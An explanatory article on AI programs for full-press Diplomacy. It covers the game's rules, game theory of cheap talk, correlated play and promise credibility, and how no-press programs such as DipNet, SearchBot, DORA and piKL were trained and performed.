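# Negotiating agents in full-press Diplomacy: what private natural-language communication adds to strategic play

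## What is full-press Diplomacy?

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player controls one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and tries to take territory from the others with armies and fleets. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate, mostly in private, and their agreements are not binding. Players call the messages they exchange "press", and full press is the form of the game in which any player may write anything to any other in ordinary language.

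Computer scientists have written programs for Diplomacy since the 1980s. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, contrast it with chess, Go and poker, where talking to an opponent has no value. A Diplomacy player has to find partners among the opponents because of the rules for combat.

### The rules

The map has 75 provinces on land and sea, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each supply centre supports one army or fleet, so a power that gains centres can also gain units. Russia starts with four centres and the other six powers with three each, which leaves twelve unowned. A player who controls 18, a majority, wins the game outright. The game has no dice, and under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, the only element of chance is which power each player gets.

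The game starts in 1901, and every year has a spring turn and a fall turn. A turn opens with negotiation, for which the rulebook allows 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at the same moment. There are four kinds of order:

- Hold: the unit stays where it is.
- Move: the unit goes to a neighbouring province. Armies cannot enter the sea and fleets cannot go inland.
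- Support: the unit stays put and adds its strength to another unit's move or defence. The other unit may belong to another power.
- Convoy: a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another.

A unit that loses its province retreats or leaves the board. After each fall turn, a power takes control of any supply centre its units occupy and keeps those it has left empty. It then builds or removes units until it has as many units as supply centres. Players may not talk during retreats and builds.

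### A contest for Bohemia

Every unit has a strength of 1, and a province can hold only one unit. Suppose that Austria orders its army in Vienna to Bohemia, an empty province, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. It is 1 against 1, so both moves fail, and they would fail again each time the players repeated them. If Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which also borders Bohemia, it can support the Austrian move. Austria then enters Bohemia with a strength of 2 against 1. Italy could instead support Germany, which would let the German army in, or support neither, which would leave Bohemia empty.

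| Italy's army in Tyrolia | Germany's army in Munich | What happens when Austria orders Vienna to Bohemia |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Moves to Bohemia | 1 against 1: both moves fail |
| Supports Austria | Moves to Bohemia | 2 against 1: Austria enters Bohemia |
| Supports Germany | Moves to Bohemia | 1 against 2: Germany enters Bohemia, next to Vienna |
| Moves to Vienna | Holds | Austria enters Bohemia, and Italy walks into Vienna behind it |

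Bohemia is not a supply centre, but Vienna is. In the last row Austria has swapped a home centre for an empty province.

Austria starts with two armies and a fleet, and only the army in Vienna is next to Bohemia, so it cannot easily do without Italy here. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) observe in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* that a lone player often lacks the units to back up an attack and needs others' help. A unit that supports another gives up its own move for the turn. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate their program with a bargain in which Austria asks Italy for support into Bohemia and Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return.

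Support counts only if it matches the move the other unit makes, so an Italian order to support Austria's move from Vienna to Bohemia is wasted if Austria moves elsewhere. An attack on the supporting unit can also cancel the support. If Germany had a second army in Silesia, it could move that army to Bohemia and attack Tyrolia from Munich. The Italian support would then fail, and the contest for Bohemia would be back at 1 against 1.

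All orders are revealed at the same time, so Austria must commit its army before it can see whether Italy has kept its promise of support. In an example from the rulebook, Russia tells Germany that it will leave Prussia but stays, which blocks both the German army ordered into Prussia and the fleet ordered into the space behind that army. Acting against a player with whom one has an agreement is a betrayal, which players call a stab.

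Austria therefore needs three separate skills. It needs skill at moving units, to recognize that Bohemia is worth taking and work out which orders would win it. It must also judge from Italy's messages what Italy will do, and it must persuade Italy to support it rather than Germany. A player can be strong in one skill and weak in another, and it is impossible to tell from the final score alone which skills earned it.

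### How games end

Of the 156,468 games between people that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected for *No Press Diplomacy*, about 40 per cent had a single winner and about 60 per cent ended in a draw. When one power pulls ahead, the others commonly join forces to hold it back. Tournaments often stop games at a fixed date instead of playing on to a win or a draw.

Some scoring systems share a draw equally among the survivors, while others count supply centres. Bakhtin and colleagues stopped their games at the end of 1908 and used a sum-of-squares rule. If power *i* finishes with *n*ᵢ centres, its share of the score is

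*n*ᵢ² / (*n*₁² + *n*₂² + … + *n*₇²).

If a game stops with the powers on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares of these numbers add up to 238. The leader therefore scores 100/238, or 42 per cent, and the power with two centres scores less than 2 per cent. A player with no hope of reaching 18 centres still has good reason to fight for every one.

### What players may say

In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players cannot send messages, but they can still signal through their orders. Supporting another power's unit without being asked works as an offer of alliance, and players often take an early move into another power's home centre as an act of war, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes. Some websites accept impossible orders, which players can also use as signals. Paquette and colleagues imagine Russia ordering its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London.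 The order has no effect, but France may take the hint and attack England.

Other games allow messages only in a formal language. The main one comes from the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), a project that lets programs play against one another. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* builds the language up in 14 levels, numbered from 0 to 130. Level 0 is no-press. Level 10 adds offers of peace and alliance, level 20 adds proposals for particular orders, and the highest level adds explanations. At level 20 Austria could put its request to Italy like this:

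`PRP (XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) SUP (AUS AMY VIE) MTO BOH))`

PRP stands for a proposal, and XDO for an order that someone is to give. The rest is the order itself, in which Italy's army in Tyrolia supports the move of Austria's army from Vienna to Bohemia. Italy can accept, refuse, or reply that the matter is none of Austria's business. Austria would need level 30, which has a word for "and", to combine Bohemia and Bulgaria in a single deal.

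In public press, players write what they like but everyone reads it, so the victim of a planned attack sees the plan. Full press lets players write privately, so Italy can promise the support of its unit in Tyrolia to both Austria and Germany, and neither will know until the orders appear. Most people play full press, at least online. Of the standard-map games that Paquette and colleagues collected, 105,266 allowed private messages, 33,279 allowed no messages and 1,290 allowed only public ones.

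### What players write, and how much

Most messages concern moves (past, present or planned), the terms of alliances, or news about third parties, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). For example, a player might ask whether Turkey has been in touch. A few messages are small talk. Niculae and colleagues found a player asking whether another had seen *Game of Thrones*.

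Human players seldom state their plans in full. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators record the game actions expressed in 8,878 utterances from human games, each between a word and several sentences long. About half (4,412) expressed none. Only 598 gave all the information needed to identify the action. The remaining 3,868 left something out, such as which unit would move or what the writer was agreeing to, and a reader had to infer it from the board and the conversation so far. For example, "I will support you there" is clear to someone who knows where "there" is and which unit could reach it. A program has to work out both before it can evaluate the promise.

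The number of messages depends on the pace of the game. Niculae and colleagues studied 249 online games in which a season lasted nine days on average. Half of these games had more than 515 messages, and a quarter had more than 750. Among messages at least a sentence long, over half had five or more sentences. Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy, or about 320 per game. Their program, Cicero, played fast games with five minutes for each negotiation, and it sent and received 292 messages per game on average. That is about 18 messages in each of the sixteen negotiations between 1901 and 1908, counting only messages to or from one of the seven players.

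Friendly messages do not reliably predict what a player will do next. In one exchange studied by Niculae and colleagues, Germany offers its long-standing ally Austria support for a campaign in the east. Austria calls it "a perfect plan", thanks Germany warmly, and then invades German territory. Economists call such messages, which players can send without penalty and which bind nobody, cheap talk.

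### Some technical terms

Research on Diplomacy programs uses some terms from game theory and machine learning. A *policy* gives a probability for each action a player might take in a given situation. For example, Austria might estimate that the Italian army in Tyrolia will stay there with probability 0.8 and attack Vienna with probability 0.2. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position, such as its expected share of the final score. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected value, given a prediction of what the other players will do.

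Some invented numbers show how the three fit together. Suppose that Germany stays out of Bohemia and that Austria sees a 20 per cent chance of Italy attacking Vienna. The value function puts Austria's expected score at 20 per cent if it enters Bohemia and keeps Vienna, 8 per cent if it enters Bohemia and loses Vienna, and 16 per cent if it stays at home. Entering Bohemia is the best response, because it is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6 per cent. Staying at home becomes better once Austria puts the chance of an Italian attack above one third. A reassuring message from Italy therefore changes Austria's orders only if it lowers that estimate from above one third to below it.

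An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that follows an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average. This guarantee doesn't hold with seven players, because the others may depart from the equilibrium or work together against the program.

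In *self-play*, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. With enough computing power, it can find an unbeatable policy for a two-player game of that kind. In Diplomacy, the copies may settle into habits that no human ally would understand. *Behavioural cloning* avoids this by training a model to imitate the moves people made in recorded games, but the model also learns their mistakes. A *language model* is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes messages by predicting repeatedly.

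### Programs from 1988 to 2026

- 1988: Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann described Diplomat, an early program for the game.
- 2002: A group of programmers founded DAIDE, by the account in Diplomacy AI - Albert's *DAIDE*.
- 2019: Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet, a no-press program, on recorded human games.
- 2022: Meta AI introduced Diplodocus for no-press play and Cicero for full press.
- 2023: Mukobi and colleagues proposed, in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant that rewards players for keeping fewer units than their centres would support.
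- August 2025: *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) supplied a harness, software that describes the game to a language model in text, passes on its messages and turns its answers into legal orders.
- December 2025: *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared how people and language models negotiate.
- February 2026: *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined how the messages of language models change as the models learn the game by trial and reward.
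- June 2026: *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used negotiation in Welfare Diplomacy as a test of machine translation.

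## How does private talk change the game?

When two players have exactly opposed interests, neither can gain by talking to the other. Suppose only England and Germany are left on the board and each wants to win outright. If a message from England changed Germany's orders in England's favour, Germany would lose as much as England gained, so Germany does better to ignore it. England has the same reason to ignore Germany. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that every equilibrium of such a game gives the players the same payoffs as one in which the messages carry no information.

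With seven players, the shares of the score also add up to 100 per cent. But any two players can both gain if a third loses, so England and France may have good reason to believe each other. Each of the 21 possible pairs can talk privately. Private talk becomes less valuable as fewer powers matter to the result, and once only two do, they are in the same position as England and Germany above.

### Cheap talk

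Cheap talk is not binding and does not directly affect the score. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that it works by influencing the choices of listeners who believe it.

Austria is free to ignore everything Italy writes. If it does, Italy has no reason to write anything meaningful, so Austria is right to keep ignoring it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it an absurd prediction for people who share a language. They think people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

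A speaker often wants the listener to believe something close to the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what a speaker can convey in that case. Suppose Turkey knows how dangerous Russia is to Austria, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Austria thinks every value is equally likely. Austria wants to send a share of its units east equal to the danger. Turkey also profits when Austria fights Russia, so it would like that share to be 0.1 higher.

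If Austria took Turkey's numbers at face value, Turkey would add 0.1 to each. Austria would then subtract 0.1, Turkey would add 0.2, and the numbers would become meaningless. A vaguer report can still be informative. Suppose Turkey says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and Austria responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, Turkey would like Austria to send 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. When the danger is lower, Turkey prefers 0.15 and truthfully says "low", because its only possible exaggeration, "high", would bring too large a response. If Turkey wanted an extra 0.25 or more, Austria could not rely on even these two words.

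Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The report can be more informative when the two players' preferences are closer. An ally's news about a third power may therefore be worth hearing even if the ally is known to exaggerate.

Players in Diplomacy also talk about their own plans, and the speaker can still decide whether to carry them out. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such messages. A message is *self-signalling* if only a speaker who is telling the truth would want the listener to believe it. It is *self-committing* if the speaker has an incentive to do what it promised once the listener believes it.

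### Two allies, two targets

Suppose Germany has one army in Denmark and one in Holland. England has a fleet in the North Sea and France has a fleet in Helgoland Bight, and each fleet borders both provinces. An English attack alone would fail at 1 against 1, but with French support it would succeed at 2 against 1. The German armies cannot help each other, because Denmark and Holland do not share a border, and they cannot attack the fleets at sea.

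England must choose which province to attack, and France must choose which attack to support. Suppose either capture is worth 3 to each of them, because England gains a supply centre and France will face one fewer German army. If their choices differ, both get 0.

Without talk, and with no reason to prefer one province, each ally might choose at random. Their choices would match half the time, so each would gain ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 on average. If England writes "I am attacking Denmark" and France believes it, both can attack Denmark and gain 3 each. The message passes both tests. England would not want France to believe it if the real target were Holland, and once France believes it, England does best by attacking Denmark.

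Two players could also coordinate on a target without talking if they followed a convention, such as always choosing the province that comes first in the alphabet. Players of no-press Diplomacy have to rely on such conventions. Farrell and Rabin point out that a convention seldom fits the situation at hand, whereas two people who talk can pick the better target.

Talk helps less if the allies disagree about the target. If England insists on Denmark and France on Holland, their messages don't produce a shared plan. Farrell and Rabin warn that the haggling can wipe out much of the gain. The loss is limited, though, because either player can give in and say "you choose". With enough rounds of talk, neither should end up worse off than under the other's favourite plan, but a five-minute negotiation may not allow that many.

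### A promise that words cannot support

France and Germany might instead agree to leave their common border undefended while they both attack England. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, an essay by a Diplomacy player, uses this situation as an example of the prisoner's dilemma. The essay gives no numbers, but the payoffs below are in the right order for a prisoner's dilemma. France's payoff comes first in each cell.

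| | Germany keeps its promise | Germany breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| France keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| France breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Germany keeps its promise, France gets 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If Germany breaks its promise, France gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. France therefore does better by breaking its promise either way, and so does Germany. In a single round, France's message "I will stay out of Munich" changes nothing, because France would want Germany to believe it whether or not it was true, and would have no reason to honour it once Germany believed it.

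Farrell and Rabin also discuss a harder case, a stag hunt, which can easily be recast as a joint attack. Two allies get 9 each if both attack and 7 each if both stay at home. If only one attacks, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who expects the ally to attack with probability *p* gets 9*p* on average by attacking and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) by staying at home, so attacking is better only if *p* is above 7/8.

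A promise to attack is self-committing here, because a player who expects to be believed does best to attack. But it is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to stay at home also wants the other to attack, since he then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise should not influence the other player. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that his argument is strong but suspect that talk would help a good deal in practice. They note that people lie less than game theory predicts, and that in experiments with moderate stakes, many people treat even the prisoner's dilemma as a game in which they want to cooperate if the other player does.

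### Why it matters who can hear

If Germany has a third army, in Kiel, that army can support the defence of either Denmark or Holland, since Kiel borders both. If it supports the province under attack, the attack fails at 2 against 2. England and France now have to agree on a target and also keep Germany from guessing it.

| England attacks | France supports an attack on | Kiel supports Denmark | Kiel supports Holland |
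|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Denmark | Fails | Succeeds |
| Holland | Holland | Succeeds | Fails |
| Denmark | Holland | Fails | Fails |
| Holland | Denmark | Fails | Fails |

**Without communicating, the allies can guarantee a success rate of 1/4, but no more.** If each chooses between the two provinces with equal probability, their orders match half the time, and Germany guards the wrong province in half of those cases. To see why they cannot guarantee more, let England attack Denmark with probability *p* and France support an attack on Denmark with probability *q*. The allies succeed with probability *pq* if Kiel supports Holland and with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if it supports Denmark. The product of these probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. At least one of them must therefore be 1/4 or less, and Germany can choose the defence that produces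 it.

**With private talk, the rate rises to 1/2.** England tosses a coin and tells France the result, so their choices always match. Germany, which does not know the result, guards the wrong province half the time. The allies cannot do better, because Germany can toss its own coin to decide which province to guard.

**If Germany hears everything, the rate falls back to 1/4.** If the allies announce their target openly, Germany can guard it every time, so they do better to leave it out of their messages and go back to guessing. A more elaborate public conversation does not help unless they share a secret code, because when it ends, Germany knows as much about each ally's choice as the other ally does. The calculation for silence then applies to whatever is still uncertain.

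Game theorists call the private plan *correlated play*, an idea that goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). In a correlated strategy, players base their actions on random events that need not be independent, such as a coin two of them have seen. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) calls such a strategy a correlated equilibrium if no player, knowing only their own suggested action, can gain by doing something else while the others follow their suggestions. England and France meet this condition when they follow their coin. An agreement between France and Germany to keep their promises on the border would not meet it, because either player would still gain by breaking their promise.

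Correlated play can also help two players who partly compete. In an example of Aumann's, each player either yields or advances. They get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both advance; if only one advances, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. A referee picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, with equal probability, and privately tells each player only their own move. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other will yield or advance, and expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from advancing. Both players therefore obey and get 5 on average, more than the 4⅔ they would each get by randomizing independently in equilibrium. Diplomacy has no such referee, and a third power that offered to act as one would have interests of its own. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review that borrows Aumann's title, points out that even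 a referee cannot help both players when they are exactly opposed.

*An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games* (Moreno and Wooders, 1998) tested people on a game with the same structure as the attack on Denmark and Holland. Three players, Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. Blue and Red won $7.50 each if all three choices matched, and otherwise White won $15. Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to write to one another on computers, with a separate window for each pair and another for all three.

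Blue and Red won 31 of 69 games, or 45 per cent, which is close to the half that private coordination should yield and well above a quarter. They made the same choice in 59 games. Of the ten failures, four seem to have come from last-minute proposals to switch and three from a player who did not choose as agreed. In one conversation, Blue and Red decided to announce "circle" publicly and then choose it, hoping that White would suspect a bluff, but Red chose a square and they lost. In further sessions, people played three times with new partners. In the second and third rounds, pairs failed to match only once in 40 games and won 20. Moreno and Wooders compared these results with theory but did not run a silent or a public version of the game, as later experiments with language models did.

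The benefit of a secret plan grows with the number of allies. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) compares what a team can guarantee against one opponent with and without a way to synchronize its choices. With *n* players, including the opponent, and *m* actions each, synchronizing multiplies the guaranteed result by at most *m*ⁿ⁻². For three players with two actions the limit is 2, which the attack on Germany reaches (1/2 against 1/4). If six allies all had to pick the same one of two targets, they would succeed once in 64 attempts without communicating and half the time with a private plan, a ratio of 32.

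Allies who keep talking can also pool what they learn. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) includes an example of a teammate who only observes the game and reports on it. This "spy" improves the team's result if teammates can communicate during play, but not if they can only agree on a plan beforehand. Similarly, if France learned from Germany where the army in Kiel was going and told England, the attack would succeed every time.

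These results apply to teams whose members all want the same thing. With enough communication, such a team can act as a single player, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains. But allies in Diplomacy compete for the same 34 centres, so France may have reason to tell Germany about the coin.

### What makes a promise credible?

The rules of Diplomacy do not penalize broken promises, though some experiments with programs have added a penalty. To decide whether to believe a promise, a player has to look for other reasons the speaker might keep it.

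**Shared interest** is the simplest reason to keep an agreement, because it requires no punishment. France will support England's attack on Denmark as long as a weaker Germany benefits France. But that benefit comes in later turns, so it disappears on the last turn of a game with a fixed end, when France no longer needs to fear the German army. The shared interest also ends if England has 17 centres, because capturing Denmark would then win England the game.

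The scoring rule can also turn a fair exchange into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the powers hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres under the sum-of-squares rule. On the last turn, the two leading powers might promise to support each other so that each can take one centre from the power with six. If neither can succeed without the other's support, and withholding support carries no penalty, their percentage shares of the score would be as follows, with the leader's first.

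| | Second power gives support | Second power withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gives support | 47, 32 | 41, 33 |
| Leader withholds it | 49, 26 | 42, 27 |

Both players do better if both keep the promise than if neither does. But each gains one or two points by withholding support, whatever the other does, because helping the other grow increases the total by which both scores are divided.

**Repeated turns** can make such a promise worth keeping earlier in the game. Suppose France and Germany face the same choice on their border every turn, and Germany keeps its promise until France breaks its own, then never trusts France again. By breaking its promise, France gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 on every later turn (1 instead of 3). France should keep its promise if it expects at least one more turn on average, which requires at least a 50% chance that the game continues after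 each turn.

Players have less reason to keep promises when they know which turn is the last. If both will break their promises in the fall of 1908, neither has anything to lose by breaking them in the spring, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, back to 1901. Real players seldom reason that far back, and the argument fails if they sometimes share a target, as England and France did in Denmark. Still, the argument suggests that promises deserve less trust as the end approaches.

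The calculation also assumes that the victim can hit back. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes an opening called the Key Lepanto, in which Austria lets an Italian army deep into its territory so that the two can surprise Turkey. Italy can then keep what it has occupied. Austrian players very often refuse the plan, even when Italian players beg for it and are right that it would benefit both sides. A bargain is safer if neither side has to give up much before the other delivers.

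Long alliances also tempt players to cheat a little. In a variant with a larger map, the player who wrote the essay once took Yemen after promising it to his ally Turkey. He said he was only protecting it from India. To save the alliance, Turkey accepted the excuse, but it attacked him several game years later, partly because of Yemen.

**Reputation within the game** depends on the other five players. They can all see from the orders that France attacked Germany, but they did not see the private promise that France broke. Germany can tell them about it, but its complaint is cheap talk too, and Germany would gain by making it whether or not it was true. A visible attack on a long-standing partner is harder to explain away. Even so, a player who can reach 18 centres on the next turn no longer needs a good reputation.

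**The threat of telling others** works before a promise is broken as well as after. If France and England have planned an attack on Germany, each can ruin it by informing Germany, so each has a reason to keep the other satisfied. The threat is weak if the informer would lose as much as the partner, or if Germany would not believe the warning.

A betrayed player who can no longer win can still decide who does. After Turkey's attack, the same player opened his territory to Germany, Turkey's main rival, and used his remaining units to help it. Turkey fell from near the top to a distant third. He hoped the story would also protect him in later games. Another player objected in the comments that players should never carry a grudge into another game. Cicero's opponents could not see usernames during play, which made it hard to carry a reputation from one game to the next. Moreno and Wooders kept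 their players anonymous for a similar reason, since a player who could be identified might be punished later for breaking an agreement.

### What speaking can cost

France can leak England's plan to Germany. If France reveals the target with probability *r* and Germany believes it, the attack on Denmark or Holland succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)/2. Without private talk, the attack succeeds with probability 1/4, so talking is better as long as *r* is below one half. England should therefore be willing to talk to a fairly unreliable ally if the attack requires one. If England could take Denmark alone by surprise, any message about it would add risk with no benefit.

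A player can also reveal a planned attack to its victim. Bakhtin and colleagues call this information leakage, and give the example of a program that tells another power which of that power's provinces it is about to attack. Refusing to discuss a border may be nearly as revealing as an honest answer, so a player who plans a stab often has to choose between lying and staying suspiciously silent.

Lies are risky when the listeners can talk to each other. If Austria and Germany compare Italy's promises of support from Tyrolia, both will know that Italy has lied to one of them. In public press, Italy could not make both promises. Wolitzky notes that public messages can be more credible for a similar reason, because a speaker who wants to mislead two listeners in opposite directions may have to tell them both the truth. Private messages are more flexible, because a speaker can be frank with a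 friend and tell a rival nothing.

Finally, players have to plan around agreements they cannot see. Suppose Germany correctly judges that England is equally likely to attack Denmark or Holland, and that France is equally likely to support either attack. If Germany treats these choices as independent, it puts the chance of losing Denmark at 1/4. But if England and France have privately tossed a coin to choose a shared target, the chance is 1/2, even though Germany's estimates for each player alone are still correct. Cicero needed a correction for this error when it predicted other players' joint actions. Germany's best protection may be to talk privately with whichever ally is more likely to reveal the agreement.

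## How well can programs play without talking?

Players can't negotiate in no-press games, so these games help to separate skill at moving units from skill at negotiating. Seven equally good players can each expect one seventh of the score, or 14.3 per cent. By 2022, the best no-press programs scored nearly twice that against people. If a full-press program achieves a similar score, talking may therefore have added nothing to it.

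### Learning from human games

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet by behavioural cloning. Its input was the board and the orders from the previous round of moves, which show who has been helping or attacking whom. The network chose orders one unit at a time, so each could fit the ones before it. Given a player's earlier orders for the turn, it predicted the next unit's order correctly 61 per cent of the time. It predicted a player's whole set of orders correctly 23.5 per cent of the time.

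Before DipNet, the strongest program was Albert, which follows hand-written rules. One copy of DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 29 per cent of 208 games. An equally strong program would be expected to win at most a seventh, or about 14 per cent. One copy of Albert playing against six copies of DipNet won 6 per cent of 278 games.

The researchers then trained DipNet further by self-play. Its rating hardly changed, but it cooperated less effectively. The share of its supports that went to other powers' units rose slightly, from 7.4 to 9.1 per cent, but fewer of those supports were decisive. A support is decisive if the attack or defence would have failed without it, and the share that met this test fell from 10.2 to 5.3 per cent.

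### Planning on top of imitation

A program that can calculate a best response should do better than one that only imitates. An exact calculation is impossible because a single turn allows at least 10²¹ combinations of orders. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) approximated it by sampling. Their program sampled candidate actions for one player and sets of orders for the other six. It used a value function to score every candidate against the same sets, then chose the candidate with the highest average score. Games played this way became the training data for the next version, and the process repeated.

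A program that learns only to beat its latest version may cycle through the same strategies without improving. Each new version of the strongest variant therefore learned to beat a random selection of earlier ones. One copy of this variant scored 19.4 per cent against six copies of DipNet, while one copy of DipNet scored 0.8 per cent against six copies of the variant. An opponent could still learn its weaknesses. The best programs that Anthony and colleagues built to exploit their agents won 48 per cent of the time. They did not test the agents against people.

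*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that started from an imitation of human play, called the blueprint, and planned during the game. On each turn, it took the most likely actions for every power and simulated many rounds of choices among them. After each round, every simulated player shifted towards the actions that would have done better against the others' choices. To estimate an outcome's value, SearchBot simulated two or three more turns using the blueprint and then applied a value function. The result approximated an equilibrium for that turn.

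The effect is visible on Turkey's first turn. The blueprint gave a 62 per cent probability to an opening that sends the army in Smyrna to Constantinople, and 25 per cent to one that sends it to Armenia, on Russia's border. The other two units move the same way in both. In one run, the search estimated that the Armenia opening was worth 13.8 per cent of the final score and the Constantinople opening 12.8 per cent, and it ended up choosing Armenia 83 per cent of the time.

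SearchBot had an average score of 26.6 per cent in 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play against six copies of a program. The two players averaged 39.1 per cent against DipNet, 22.5 per cent against the blueprint and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot, with 35 games against each program. All of their score against SearchBot came from five games as France. Since SearchBot used the same blueprint, planning a single turn accounts for most of the improvement.

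SearchBot was weaker near the end of games. When another power was about to win, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed to stop the leader. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed seven of its games, gave one of them 2 out of 10 for this reason.

### Self-play and human conventions

DORA, the program introduced in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned entirely by self-play, starting from random play and using no human games. It approximated an equilibrium on every turn and trained its policy and value function on the results. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly in the seven-player game with anyone except copies of itself. In a tournament against people, it averaged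 13 per cent over 50 games, roughly an average player's share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

An equilibrium policy is safe in two-player games, but that safety does not carry over to seven players, where a program needs partners who share its conventions. People use only some of the many possible conventions, and self-play gives a program no reason to settle on the same ones. Suppose copies of DORA always attack Denmark first when they could attack either Denmark or Holland. Two copies attacking Germany together will succeed. If DORA's ally is a person who expects an attack on Holland, the attack fails, although either target would have worked if both had chosen it.

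A comparison between programs supports this explanation. Two equally well-trained programs that learned separately by the same method can each look very weak when playing among copies of the other, because they have learned incompatible equilibria.

Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program had played them. They found that DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and misjudged how people would react. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. In another, as France, it attacked Italy, its only ally. But the experts noticed poor defence and blunders that had nothing to do with cooperation, so unfamiliar conventions probably explain only part of DORA's result.

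Starting self-play from an imitation of people did not solve the problem. DNVI, a version of DORA that began this way, drifted away from human play as it trained and became worse at predicting human moves. In a test against a mixed group of programs, it scored only 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for DORA.

### piKL: a price for leaving human play

piKL, which Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, ties a program to human play during planning itself. Each player has an anchor policy τ, the imitation of human play, which gives each action *a* a probability τ(*a*). Let *Q*(*a*) be the expected value of the action given what the others are likely to do. The player chooses a policy π to maximize

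*U*(π) = Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)].

The first sum is the expected value of the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in piKL), which measures how far the policy is from the anchor and is zero if the two are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this difference.

At the best policy, the player cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so every action must have the same marginal utility. Differentiating *U* with respect to π(*a*) gives

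*Q*(*a*) − λ log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)] − λ = *c*,

where *c* is the same for every action. Solving for π(*a*) gives τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) times a constant, which only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule is therefore

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Suppose people in Italy's position honour a deal with Austria 80 per cent of the time and break it 20 per cent. Honouring it is worth 0.40 of the final score to Italy, and breaking it 0.50. The odds of breaking it are then (0.2/0.8) × exp(0.10/λ).

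| λ | Odds of breaking the deal | Chance of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 37 to 1 | 97% |

At λ = 0.1, copying the anchor is worth 0.42 to Italy and carries no penalty. Always breaking the deal is worth 0.50 but carries a penalty of 0.16. Italy does best by breaking the deal 40 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.44 with a penalty of only 0.01. Pure imitation would predict a 20 per cent chance of betrayal however much Italy stood to gain, while a pure best response would predict betrayal every time, even for a tiny gain.

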